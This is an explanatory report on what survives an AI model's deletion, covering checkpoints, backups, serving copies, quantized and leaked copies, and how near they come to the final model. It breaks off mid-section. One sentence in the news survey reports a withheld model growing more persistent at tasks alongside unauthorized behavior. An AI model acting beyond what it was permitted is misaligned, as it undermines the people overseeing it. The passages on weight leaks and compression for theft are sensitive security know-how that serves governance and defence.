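# What survives when an AI model is deleted, and whether the model can be rebuilt from it

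## What does deleting a model remove, and what can outlive it?

Deleting an AI model means erasing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, of which a large language model has billions. The weights and the architecture, which fixes how the numbers combine in each calculation, together determine what the model does. The same program with different weights is a different model, and the program produces nothing useful without weights. Erasing the weights can mean overwriting the storage that holds them or, if the files are encrypted, destroying every copy of the key (cryptographic erasure).

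Deleting a model normally means deleting its final weights, the numbers that result from all stages of training. But a company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, also creates many other files during the process. Some hold earlier or altered versions of the weights. Others hold text the model wrote, or the data and code used to train the model. Even if the final weights are completely deleted, somebody may still have enough material to rebuild part of the model, or to build something about as good.

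The US Federal Trade Commission has forced a handful of companies to delete models, typically over misused data, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. *A.I.’s un-learning problem* (Pastis, 2023) gives the example of Everalbum, which had trained a facial recognition system on people's biometric data without their permission. The AI expert Lance Elliot told Pastis that a deleted model is easy to reinstate because other digital copies of it probably exist. This was his opinion rather than a description of an actual case, and it concerns copies of the finished model. A frontier training run also leaves behind other material, and whether the model can be rebuilt from that material depends on how much work it would take.

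Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 made the handling of unreleased and future models a practical matter. *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed it fell short of the company's safety standards. The Associated Press called this a delay in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), and quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,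 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had also tightened internal security to make its models harder to steal. None of this coverage mentions deleting a model, but a model that a company trains and withholds still exists as files, which somebody has to guard for as long as they exist.

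### From training run to deployed model

Frontier companies do not publish inventories of what they keep, so the clearest view of the training process comes from smaller, fully open models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code, logs, intermediate snapshots and finished weights for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They call this whole collection the "model flow". The larger models have 32 billion weights each. A frontier training run is much bigger and surely differs in its details, but the main stages are probably similar.

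The Olmo team first cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it. Pre-training then adjusted the model's weights step by step to make it better at predicting the next token. For the 32-billion-weight model, this took 5.5 trillion tokens and roughly 45 days, at first on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and later on 1,024. Before the model is worth using, the project already has a data pool, a training mix, the filtering and training code, configuration files and logs.

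At each training step an algorithm called the optimizer decides how far to move every weight. Most large runs use some variant of Adam, which for a single weight $w$ does the following (leaving out a correction that matters only early in the run):

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

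Here $g$ is the gradient, which measures how fast the prediction error rises as $w$ increases. The numbers $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the gradient and of its square, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old values fade from the averages, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which scales the whole update. For each weight, the optimizer state holds $m$, $v$ and a high-precision copy of the weight. At four bytes for each of these three numbers, the optimizer state for a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 840 GB, according to an estimate in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

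Training programs save all this regularly because large runs keep breaking down. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) cites the run that produced Meta's Llama 3 405B, which used about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days and had a failure every 2.8 hours. A checkpoint is a saved snapshot from which the run can resume. It holds the working weights, the optimizer state, the random seeds and the configuration, and it is rarely one file, since the processors write their shares separately. In one of the paper's measurements, a checkpoint of a model with only 7 billion weights came to 156 files. Some developers also save a running average of the weights, which amounts to a second, smoothed version of the model. *Goku* (2025), a report on video-generating models, lists this average among the contents of a checkpoint.

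People other than the developer can resume training from a checkpoint of this kind. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a case using OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and much smaller Allen Institute model. The researchers downloaded its end-of-pre-training checkpoint and optimizer state, then continued to the next training stage using the published configuration. They also compared four blocks of the checkpoint's weights with a copy on a second public site and found them bit-for-bit identical. This was about as easy as resuming training gets, because the model is small and its makers had published the data and code for this use.

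Developers usually shrink the learning rate $\alpha$ near the end of a run, which is called learning-rate decay or annealing. Large updates make fast progress early on, but smaller ones later let the weights settle, which raises performance. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes one common schedule, in which the rate climbs during a warm-up, stays stable for a long phase, and then decays. Another schedule, which the Olmo team used, lowers the rate gradually along a cosine curve, in their case to about a tenth of the peak. The decay phase can be short. In a preliminary experiment for *WSM* (2025), researchers took a checkpoint that had seen 7 trillion tokens and brought the rate down to zero over another 100 billion, which adds less than 1.5% to the training text. A run like that leaves checkpoints from both before and after the decay.

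After pre-training, the Olmo team trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected text, heavy on mathematics, code and question answering. They ran this stage, known as mid-training, twice in parallel and averaged the resulting weights, a technique called checkpoint merging. The stage therefore produced at least three full sets of weights, one from each run and the average, instead of the one that a single run would have produced. A day of training on long documents completed the base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to follow instructions, reason at length or act as an agent.

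Post-training adds those abilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. The Olmo team tried four learning rates side by side, producing four candidate models before evaluation and merging. Next came preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. A full attempt is called a rollout, and developers often save rollouts with their scores. The machines that generate rollouts need the current weights, so copies of the model spread to more hardware well before any customer uses it.

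The datasets get much smaller in later stages of training. For OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 22.4 TB of pre-training text, 5.14 TB for mid-training, 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 for preference tuning and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. The later datasets are still important despite their size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

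A "final" model can also become an intermediate checkpoint if training resumes. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model of the family, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The team also trained a separate branch from the same base model, Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning. Other open projects keep intermediate checkpoints too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, comes with checkpoints from six training stages.

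Deployment creates still more files. Engineers often make a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits (such as 8 or 4 instead of 16) and is smaller and cheaper to run but slightly less accurate. They load the weights onto the machines that answer users, and each of these inference copies has to be complete, though it may be split across several chips. Storage systems make backups. Product teams and customers may train the model further on their own data, which produces either a fine-tuned version with a full set of altered weights or an adapter, a small set of added weights that is useless without the original model. A developer may also use the model as a teacher in distillation, which trains a separate and usually smaller model, the student, to imitate the teacher's outputs. The service also accumulates logs of what the model wrote.

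| Leftover | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The weights as they stood at one moment of a training run, usually with what the run needs to resume | Every training stage |
| Optimizer states | Running averages for each weight, plus a high-precision copy of the weights | Every training stage, usually inside checkpoints |
| Backups | Duplicates of any other item in this table, or of the final weights | Storage systems and archives |
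| Inference copies | The complete weights, loaded on or stored beside the machines that run the model | Reinforcement learning, testing and deployment |
| Quantized copies | The same weights, rounded to fewer bits | Preparation for serving |
| Fine-tuned versions | A full set of weights, altered by further training | Product teams, researchers and customers |
| Adapters | A small set of added weights, without the model they modify | The same groups |
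| Students | The weights of a separate model that learned from the deleted model's outputs | Distillation |
| Saved outputs | Answers, reasoning text and rollouts, sometimes with scores | Reinforcement learning, testing and use |
| Training data | Text for pre-training, example answers, preference pairs, and tasks with their graders | Data teams and suppliers |
| Code | Programs for preparing data, training, evaluating and serving | Engineering teams |
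| Records | Configurations, logs, test results and internal documents | The whole project |

Code and records also contain much of what people in the field call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind a model. The staff know the rest, and deleting the model doesn't remove that knowledge.

### What counts as rebuilding a model

A deleted model can be recovered exactly, nearly or partially. Exact reconstruction recovers the same weights. Retraining from the original data will rarely achieve this, even with the same code and seeds, because large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order, and tiny rounding differences grow over millions of steps. In practice, an exact result nearly always means that somebody found a copy. Near reconstruction recovers a model of about equal capability, even if its weights differ. A good quantized copy qualifies, and so would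 a retrained model that performs as well. Partial reconstruction recovers a head start that still needs substantial training. The line between near and partial reconstruction is blurry because "about equal" depends on what one tests.

The most obvious measure of recovered capability is the rebuilt model's score divided by the deleted model's score, but this share can vary widely between tasks. If only the base model of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B survived, its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would be less than half of the final model's. Ettinger and colleagues report 43.8 for the base model and 96.2 for the final one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the base model scores between 71 and 84 depending on the subject group, against 86 for the final model. The team used different test suites for the two models, so the ratios are rough, but the gap between MATH and MMLU is too large for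 that to explain. A claim that some leftover preserves "90% of the model" means little unless it specifies the tasks.

Compute is easier to count, and a rebuild can be measured by the share of the original compute it would take. Training and evaluating the first Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. About 47 of those days went into the base model and 9 into post-training. Someone who had the base model and everything else needed could therefore rebuild the final model with at most about 16% of the original compute. The 21 extra days for Olmo 3.1 used only 224 chips, and including them raises the share to about 22%. The share could well be higher for a frontier model, because companies now rely much more on post-training.

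Those percentages assume that the rebuilder has all the other inputs, which is often the harder condition to meet. The rebuilder may lack the data, the graders for reinforcement learning, or access to a large enough cluster. Skill is the last yardstick and the hardest to quantify. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it quickly to the larger one, so the 56 days leave out most of the research that made them possible. A rebuilder without the recipe and people who have used it before has to repeat much of that research, which chip-hour counts for the final run don't include.

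## Where can a usable copy of the final weights survive?

Anyone who finds a complete copy of the final weights doesn't need to rebuild the model. They need only software that fits its architecture and enough chips to run it, not the training data, graders or recipe. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 TB, about as much as a good laptop drive holds. Another copy therefore costs a developer very little, and training and serving a large model require many copies.

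### Copies in storage

Drives fail often in a large data center, so storage systems keep files redundantly, either as full duplicates or as coded fragments from which the system can restore a lost piece. When an engineer deletes the weights, the system usually discards this redundant data too, though often after a delay. A snapshot preserves a storage volume as it stood at one moment, and a backup is a separate copy, often in another building or with another company. People make both so that they can undo a mistaken deletion, so both remain after any deletion, including an intended one. Somebody has to find and delete them separately.

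*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models with up to 375 billion weights, shows how routine this copying is. The training program saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted older ones over time, but usually kept one every 5,000 steps. A scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to Amazon S3, a cloud storage service, in case the cluster's file system failed. If that job ran until the end of training, it automatically left the final weights in at least two places, including Amazon's data centers.

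Small projects do the same. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes training a Tamil language model, tiny by current standards, on a machine with eight GPUs. About every two hours, a program copied the newest checkpoint, roughly 33 GB, to a second machine. Another program archived a copy to a local disk every 10,000 steps and at the end of each training stage. The weights from the end of a stage could therefore exist in three places.

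Testing and research create more copies. The Agaram team converted intermediate checkpoints to a common file format to evaluate them on other machines, and on one checkpoint the converted model's outputs matched the original's almost exactly. A converted copy has a different name, size and layout, so a search for the original file would miss it. Researchers who want to build on a finished model also need its weights on whatever cluster they use. At the company that trained the Laguna coding models, any researcher can replicate and adapt earlier training runs without going through the team that made them, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). As a result, probably nobody there knows offhand where every copy is, though the developers track the full history of each run, which would help them search.

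### Copies on the machines that run the model

A server must load a model into its chips' memory before it can answer questions. *λScale* (2025), a paper on services that start models on demand, reports that loading a 70-billion-weight Llama model from a solid-state drive took more than 30 seconds, about ten times as long as loading it from the server's main memory. Operators therefore cache weights both in main memory and on solid-state drives. Main memory is scarce on a platform with thousands of models, so another model may soon displace a copy there, but solid-state drives have room for more models.

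*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system of 384 AI chips that can cache a model in a pool of memory and drives that all its servers share. If operators instead cache the model in each server's own memory, every server first fetches the full model from central storage. This choice alone can change the number of cached copies from one to as many as one per server.

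*FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a model can spread from one machine to others. Operators need to do this when they start a service, wake an idle one, add servers to meet demand or replace a failed machine. The test used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights that takes up 805 GB on disk and, in this setup, runs on four GPUs. One loaded machine passed its copy along a chain to eight others in about 0.32 seconds, leaving nine complete copies on 36 GPUs in about half of one rack. The system also rearranges the weights in advance so that later loads go faster, which produces another complete copy beside the original files.

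Reinforcement learning copies the weights to other machines again with every update. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), a post-training system, the trainer transfers new weights to every group of machines that generates rollouts. A full broadcast of Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights, takes almost a minute. *TENT* (2026), software for moving data between machines, updated the weights of models about this size within tens of seconds on a cluster of 256 GPUs. Each copy ran across 16 GPUs, so the cluster presumably held about 16 complete copies at a time.

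Some designs hold more than one version of the weights. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes systems that receive new weights in a separate area of memory while the old ones are still in use, so machines don't have to stop during the transfer. *Laminar* (2025), tested on 64 to 1,024 GPUs, adds relays that keep new weights close to the rollout machines. The Laguna developers use one inference system for reinforcement learning, evaluations, internal use and customers, and the trainer sends new weights to every replica.

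Rollout machines can be in a different region from the trainer. According to *NeMo-DCR* (2026), the hosting company Fireworks sends only the changes between versions, rebuilds the full model in each region and compares the result with a checksum of the trainer's weights. A matching checksum means that the copy is exact. Someone who has an older version of the weights and the saved changes can therefore compute the final version, even after every file with the final weights has been deleted.

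When the last reinforcement learning run ends, the rollout machines hold either the final model or something very close to it. A machine that missed the last update would be one training step behind. For Kimi K2, *NeMo-DCR* estimates that a step takes about 2.8 to 3.9 hours, so the outdated copy would be only hours older than the latest one. The copies on the rollout machines will differ more from the final model if the developer later merges several models or trains further.

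No frontier company publishes how many inference copies it runs, but published setups allow a rough estimate. If 10,000 GPUs all served one model, they would hold 625 complete copies at 16 GPUs each, as in the TENT cluster, or 2,500 at four GPUs each, as in the FlashBoot test. GPU memory and main memory lose their contents when a machine loses power, so shutting down the service removes hundreds or thousands of copies at once. Copies cached on solid-state drives survive a shutdown, and whoever deletes the model could easily miss them.

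### Copies that leave the developer

Some frontier developers sell access to their models through cloud companies as well as directly. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, are available through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The models then run in a partner's data centers, so deleting every copy of the weights requires the partner's cooperation. Outsiders can't easily judge how well such a deletion would work, because the contracts governing these copies are mostly private.

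Oversight can also create copies. The website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, has a draft treaty that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations, countries would have to give an international inspectorate checkpoints on request, including the final model. Inspectors would get supervised access to training data, with protections against duplication, but for the checkpoints the draft relies on a general promise that the inspectorate will maintain robust security.

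The models in that range are far from the current frontier. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so pre-training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took $6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (5.5 \times 10^{12})$, or about $1.06 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is just over the limit in the proposed ban, so the inspectorate would mostly receive smaller models. If frontier developers also had to submit copies, some of the most valuable files in the world would be stored in a second location. Inspectors could avoid this by testing the model on the developer's own machines, but they would then depend on the developer to show them the right model.

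Copies of openly released weights can survive after the developer withdraws them. On April 15, 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of chat models, as open weights. Microsoft removed it within hours. The next day, the team apologized in a post, which Android Authority reproduced, and said it had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that by then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.

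At least one company also had a copy. OctoAI, which hosted open models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 online at about the time Microsoft withdrew it, according to the company's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. More than two years later, in July 2026, re-uploaded files were still available. The page *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, by the user alpindale, offered the largest of the models, with 141 billion weights, and showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

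Microsoft had deliberately published WizardLM-2 under a license that allowed reuse, so people copied it openly and at once. The January 2024 leak from Mistral, a French AI company, is closer to the case of a frontier company deleting an unreleased model, because Mistral had shared its model with only a few customers. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face on or about January 28, and that a link to it appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it expected prompts in the same format as Mistral's models and did unusually well on tests.

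A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the file. It was a quantized, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2. The watermark, a hidden mark for identifying a copy, didn't stop the file from spreading. Mistral doesn't seem to have tried hard to stop it either. Mensch apparently commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster consider giving credit.

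The leaked file stored its weights in about 5 bits each. Another user, 152334H, soon converted it back to 16 bits, the form that most training software expects. Conversion can't restore the precision lost to rounding, and 152334H noted that the new version's text roughly but not entirely matched the leaked file's. The new version was still good enough to build on, and by April 2025 its Hugging Face page listed 25 fine-tuned versions, 13 adapters and 50 merges with other models, although the license 152334H had attached forbade merging.

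### Is a rounded copy enough?

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* summarizes early tests in which users found the leaked model about as good as Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, or better. Nobody outside Mistral could compare the leaked model with the original weights to measure how much rounding had worsened it, but controlled experiments can measure the effect of rounding.

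Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Replay the Curvature*, describe a 4-bit format for Nvidia chips called NVFP4. Its allowed values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives. Every group of 16 weights shares a scale $s$ that stretches or shrinks this list to fit the group. The rounded version of a weight $w$ is

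$$Q(w) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s),$$

where "round" picks the nearest allowed value. Suppose that the largest weight in a group is 0.60. A simple choice of scale is $s = 0.60/6 = 0.1$, which places that weight exactly on the highest allowed value. The table shows what happens to it and to three of its neighbors. The last column does the same with 8 bits, where the allowed values are the whole numbers from −127 to 127 and the scale is $0.60/127$.

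| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Nearest allowed value | 4-bit version | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.6000 |
| −0.23 | −2.3 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.2315 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0709 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0189 |

The 8-bit version is close to the original for every weight, while the 4-bit version is noticeably less accurate and rounds the smallest weight to zero. A model can tolerate these errors because each of its intermediate results is a sum over thousands of weights, and many of the rounding errors cancel. Better methods also adjust the weights they have not yet rounded to compensate for errors in the ones they have already rounded. Including the shared scales, NVFP4 needs about 4.5 bits per weight, a little over a quarter of the space of a 16-bit copy.

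At 8 bits, the loss is usually too small to matter. The K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion weights, lost at most 0.7 points on any benchmark. At 4 bits, it lost 0.6 points. Nvidia's *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports results for two other large models rounded to 4 bits without repair training. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, fell from 95.4 to 94.2 on MATH500, a subset of MATH, and stayed at 80.0 on the harder AIME 2024 contest. Llama Nemotron Ultra, with 253 billion weights, lost 0.4 points on MATH500 and gained a point on AIME, surely by chance.

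How much accuracy a 4-bit copy loses depends on the rounding method. Ding and colleagues compared nine methods on Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights, using seven tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The best 4-bit version gave 99.35% as many correct answers as the original, and the worst gave 93.86%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the original scored 55.1, the best version overall 52.5 and the worst 43.4. The researchers also rounded the intermediate results that pass between layers, which speeds up the model but reduces its accuracy. Someone with a 4-bit copy could leave those results at 16 bits, so the loss from rounding the weights alone is probably smaller. Making the best version took about 2.7 hours on eight GPUs.

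*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) tested several models at 4 and 3 bits and found that quantization reduces accuracy more in small models than in large ones, and more on reasoning than on general knowledge. At 4 bits, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tasks, while the version with 4 billion weights lost much more on the AIME 2025 math contest. At 3 bits, reasoning got worse in all the models. Low-bit models may also write longer reasoning to reach an answer, which accuracy scores don't measure.

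For a frontier model, an 8-bit copy or a carefully made 4-bit copy is a near reconstruction, at least on tests like these. There is less evidence for long agent tasks, because Ding and colleagues capped each answer at 8,192 tokens and an agent that works for a day produces far more. Small errors might accumulate over such a task, or the agent might notice and fix them.

If a developer finishes or serves a model in low precision, the quantized file is the final model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores 1.6 trillion weights in 805 GB, or about 4 bits per weight, and the official release of DeepSeek R1 uses 8 bits. Deleting a 16-bit master but keeping the low-precision serving copies would leave the version that people used intact.

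### Heavier compression and missing pieces

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further a copy can shrink if it is trained again afterwards. They cut Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to about 1.15 bits per weight, then repaired it by training it on about a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text in its original pre-training. Its MMLU score fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same repair training, about what guessing achieves on MMLU's four-choice questions, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the compressed weights.

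The MMLU score overstates how well the repair worked. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted ordinary web text, and the error rose from 3.28 for the original to 3.69 for the repaired model. The error is logarithmic, so the repaired model typically gave the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability that the original did. The repair included training on instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

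The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B's MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 65.5 at 3 bits per weight, and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so more training might have closed some of the gap. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights might still work when compressed to 0.1 bits per weight. They base this on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and did not test what the compressed model could do. A small average difference doesn't show that the model still works. Most weights in a large model are close to zero, so replacing them all with zero would also give a small squared error, but it would destroy the model. The claim could still be right, but 0.1 bits per weight is so far below the range tested for large models that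 it needs a direct test.

A copy can also be incomplete. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of neighboring layers from several open models, then repaired the models with a little fine-tuning. Scores on question-answering tests held up well until a large share of the layers was gone, up to half in some models. Each experiment needed only one GPU. But they chose the layers whose removal would change the calculation least, and a failed drive or half-finished deletion would not select layers that way. Question answering is also a fairly easy test for a damaged model, because it relies heavily on stored knowledge and needs few steps of reasoning.

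Which part goes missing depends on how the developer divided the model among its machines. If each GPU holds a group of whole layers, losing one GPU's share resembles the layer experiments. The K2-Horizon team instead split the individual weight matrices across the eight GPUs in a machine, so each GPU held a slice of every layer. Zhu and colleagues did the same across four GPUs. Losing one of those four slices removes about a quarter of most layers, and the layer experiments are of little use for predicting whether a short repair could fix that.

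In a large fleet the repair may be unnecessary. Machines that serve the same model usually divide it in the same way, so the slice missing from one machine exists on all the others. Several incomplete copies can be combined into a complete one if they come from the same version of the model and together include every slice. Finding only a fragment on one server is therefore weak evidence that the whole model is gone.

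## How close do saved training checkpoints come to the final model?

When no copy of the final weights survives, a training checkpoint is usually the best substitute. How close it comes to the final model depends mostly on when the developer saved it. The last checkpoint of the last training stage normally contains the final weights or weights only hours older. A checkpoint from the end of pre-training lacks everything that post-training added, and one from halfway through pre-training also lacks the second half of pre-training. Someone with several checkpoints can get somewhat closer to the final model by averaging them, which takes almost no compute.

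### How often developers save, and what they keep

Saving slows training down, but after a crash the run has to repeat everything since the last save. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on Ant Group's trillion-weight model Ling-1T, gives a formula for the best compromise. Suppose that each save costs $C$ minutes, that the run saves every $s$ minutes, and that it fails $F$ times a day. Leaving out the fixed time each restart takes, the minutes lost per day are

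$$E(s) = \frac{1440\,C}{s} + \frac{F s}{2}.$$

A day has 1,440 minutes, so $1440\,C/s$ is the time spent on saving. On average, a failure comes halfway between two saves, so $Fs/2$ is the time spent repeating lost work. The total is smallest at $s = \sqrt{2880\,C/F}$. For example, with one failure a day and saves that take 48 seconds each, the best interval is 48 minutes, which is also the interval the Ling team used.

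*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 55 days of measurements from training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on 504 GPUs. The run saved 523 checkpoints. During the main part of pre-training it saved about every 2.2 hours, and each save took roughly 18 seconds. Training ended abnormally 23 times, about once every 56 hours, and each failure lost an hour of work on average. With these numbers, the best interval between saves would have been 45 minutes, about a third of the actual one.

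Larger clusters fail more often. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. If a save there also took 18 seconds, the best interval between saves would be about four minutes.

Each Solar Open checkpoint took up about 1.3 TB, including the optimizer state. Over the 55 days, storage use grew from 450 TB to 963 TB, mainly because of checkpoints. That growth equals nearly 400 checkpoints, so the operators probably kept most of the 523. They had little reason to delete any, since the storage system was still less than half full.

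*An Efficient Checkpointing System for Large Machine Learning Model Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that restarting after a crash requires only the latest checkpoint. In the paper's tests with small GPT-2 models, old checkpoints accumulated until the researchers added a program that regularly deleted them, which kept storage use constant. K2-Horizon's developers instead kept an occasional old checkpoint.

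Developers keep older checkpoints partly in case of a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error from which a training run sometimes never recovers. The latest checkpoint may already be damaged, so engineers may need an earlier one. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused a spike by training a small model with far too high a learning rate. They averaged three checkpoints from before the spike and resumed training from the result, and the new run got past the point where the first had failed.

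Another reason is that developers may want to train longer than planned. *WSM* explains that once the learning rate has decayed, extending the run normally means going back to a checkpoint from before the decay. Developers who want that option have to keep the checkpoint.

Researchers also use old checkpoints for experiments. While preparing data for Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion weights, Nvidia's researchers used the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano to test whether training on some new multiple-choice questions would help (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). They had pre-trained Nano on 25 trillion tokens. For the test, they took its checkpoint from 24.9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, about 1 billion of which came from the new questions. Its MMLU score rose slightly, from 77.22 to 77.51. Nvidia had therefore kept a checkpoint from within 0.4% of the end of pre-training,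 which was useful because it was so close to the finished model.

Some of the most frequent saves never reach a disk and are lost when the training machines shut down. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps small records of recent changes in the machines' memory and moves full checkpoints, which survive a shutdown, to remote storage in the background.

Reinforcement learning runs save checkpoints too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such runs, describes one in which a training step normally took about 735 seconds but took 965 when it coincided with a save. Saving after every step would have slowed that run by almost a third, so engineers save less often. The same work recommends writing each checkpoint to a fast local drive and then copying it to network storage, which leaves it in two places. It also warns that a program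 can write a model to a machine's local disk while its engineers believe it is writing to shared storage, which leaves a copy where nobody expects one.

### How averaging checkpoints imitates the end of a run

A checkpoint from just before learning-rate decay scores worse than the finished base model, even though most of the training is behind it. Checkpoint merging recovers much of this difference without further training. The merged model is a weighted average of checkpoints $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ from one run, where each $\theta_j$ stands for the model's full list of weights:

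$$\hat\theta = \sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\,\theta_j, \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j = 1.$$

The derivation in *WSM* rewrites this average in terms of what happened between saves. Let $u_i$ be the total change in the weights between checkpoint $i-1$ and checkpoint $i$, so that $\theta_j = \theta_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_j$. The change $u_i$ is part of checkpoint $i$ and of every later checkpoint. In the average, it therefore gets the combined share of all of these:

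$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,u_i, \qquad w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + \dots + c_k.$$

None of the $c_j$ is negative, so the factors $w_i$ never grow as $i$ increases. The merged model contains most of the early changes and less and less of the later ones. Learning-rate decay has much the same effect, because it makes the later updates smaller.

Suppose a run saved three checkpoints, and one weight had the values 0.50, 0.62 and 0.53 in them. A plain average gives each checkpoint a share of one-third.

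| Checkpoint | Value of the weight | Change since the previous checkpoint | Factor $w_i$ | Contribution to the merged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | +0.12 | 2/3 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.53 | −0.09 | 1/3 | −0.03 |
| Merged | | | | 0.55 |

Averaging the three values also gives 0.55. A run that started from checkpoint 0 and made the first change at two-thirds of its size and the second at one-third would have ended at the same value. With more checkpoints, a plain average scales the successive changes by factors that fall in equal steps toward zero, like a learning rate that decays linearly.

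The shares can also be calculated from the factors. For any decreasing set of factors, the shares are $c_k = w_k$ for the last checkpoint, $c_0 = 1 - w_1$ for the first, and $c_j = w_j - w_{j+1}$ for those in between. For example, shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for the three checkpoints imitate a decay that keeps 90% of the change $u_1$ and 50% of the change $u_2$, and give a merged weight of 0.563.

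The imitation is only approximate. If the learning rate had really fallen, the weights would have taken a slightly different path, with different gradients. The derivation leaves out this difference and the optimizer's running averages, and only experiments can show how much these omissions matter.

Li and colleagues explain why averaging checkpoints should improve a model. Near the best values of the weights, the prediction error grows roughly with the square of the distance from them. If a weight is 0.3 too high in one checkpoint and 0.2 too low in another, the squares are 0.09 and 0.04. The averaged weight is only 0.05 too high, and the square of that is 0.0025. At a constant learning rate, the updates stay large enough to overshoot repeatedly, so the checkpoints scatter around good values and many of their errors cancel. After the learning rate has fully decayed, the checkpoints lie close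 together, and averaging them gains little.

### What the merging experiments found

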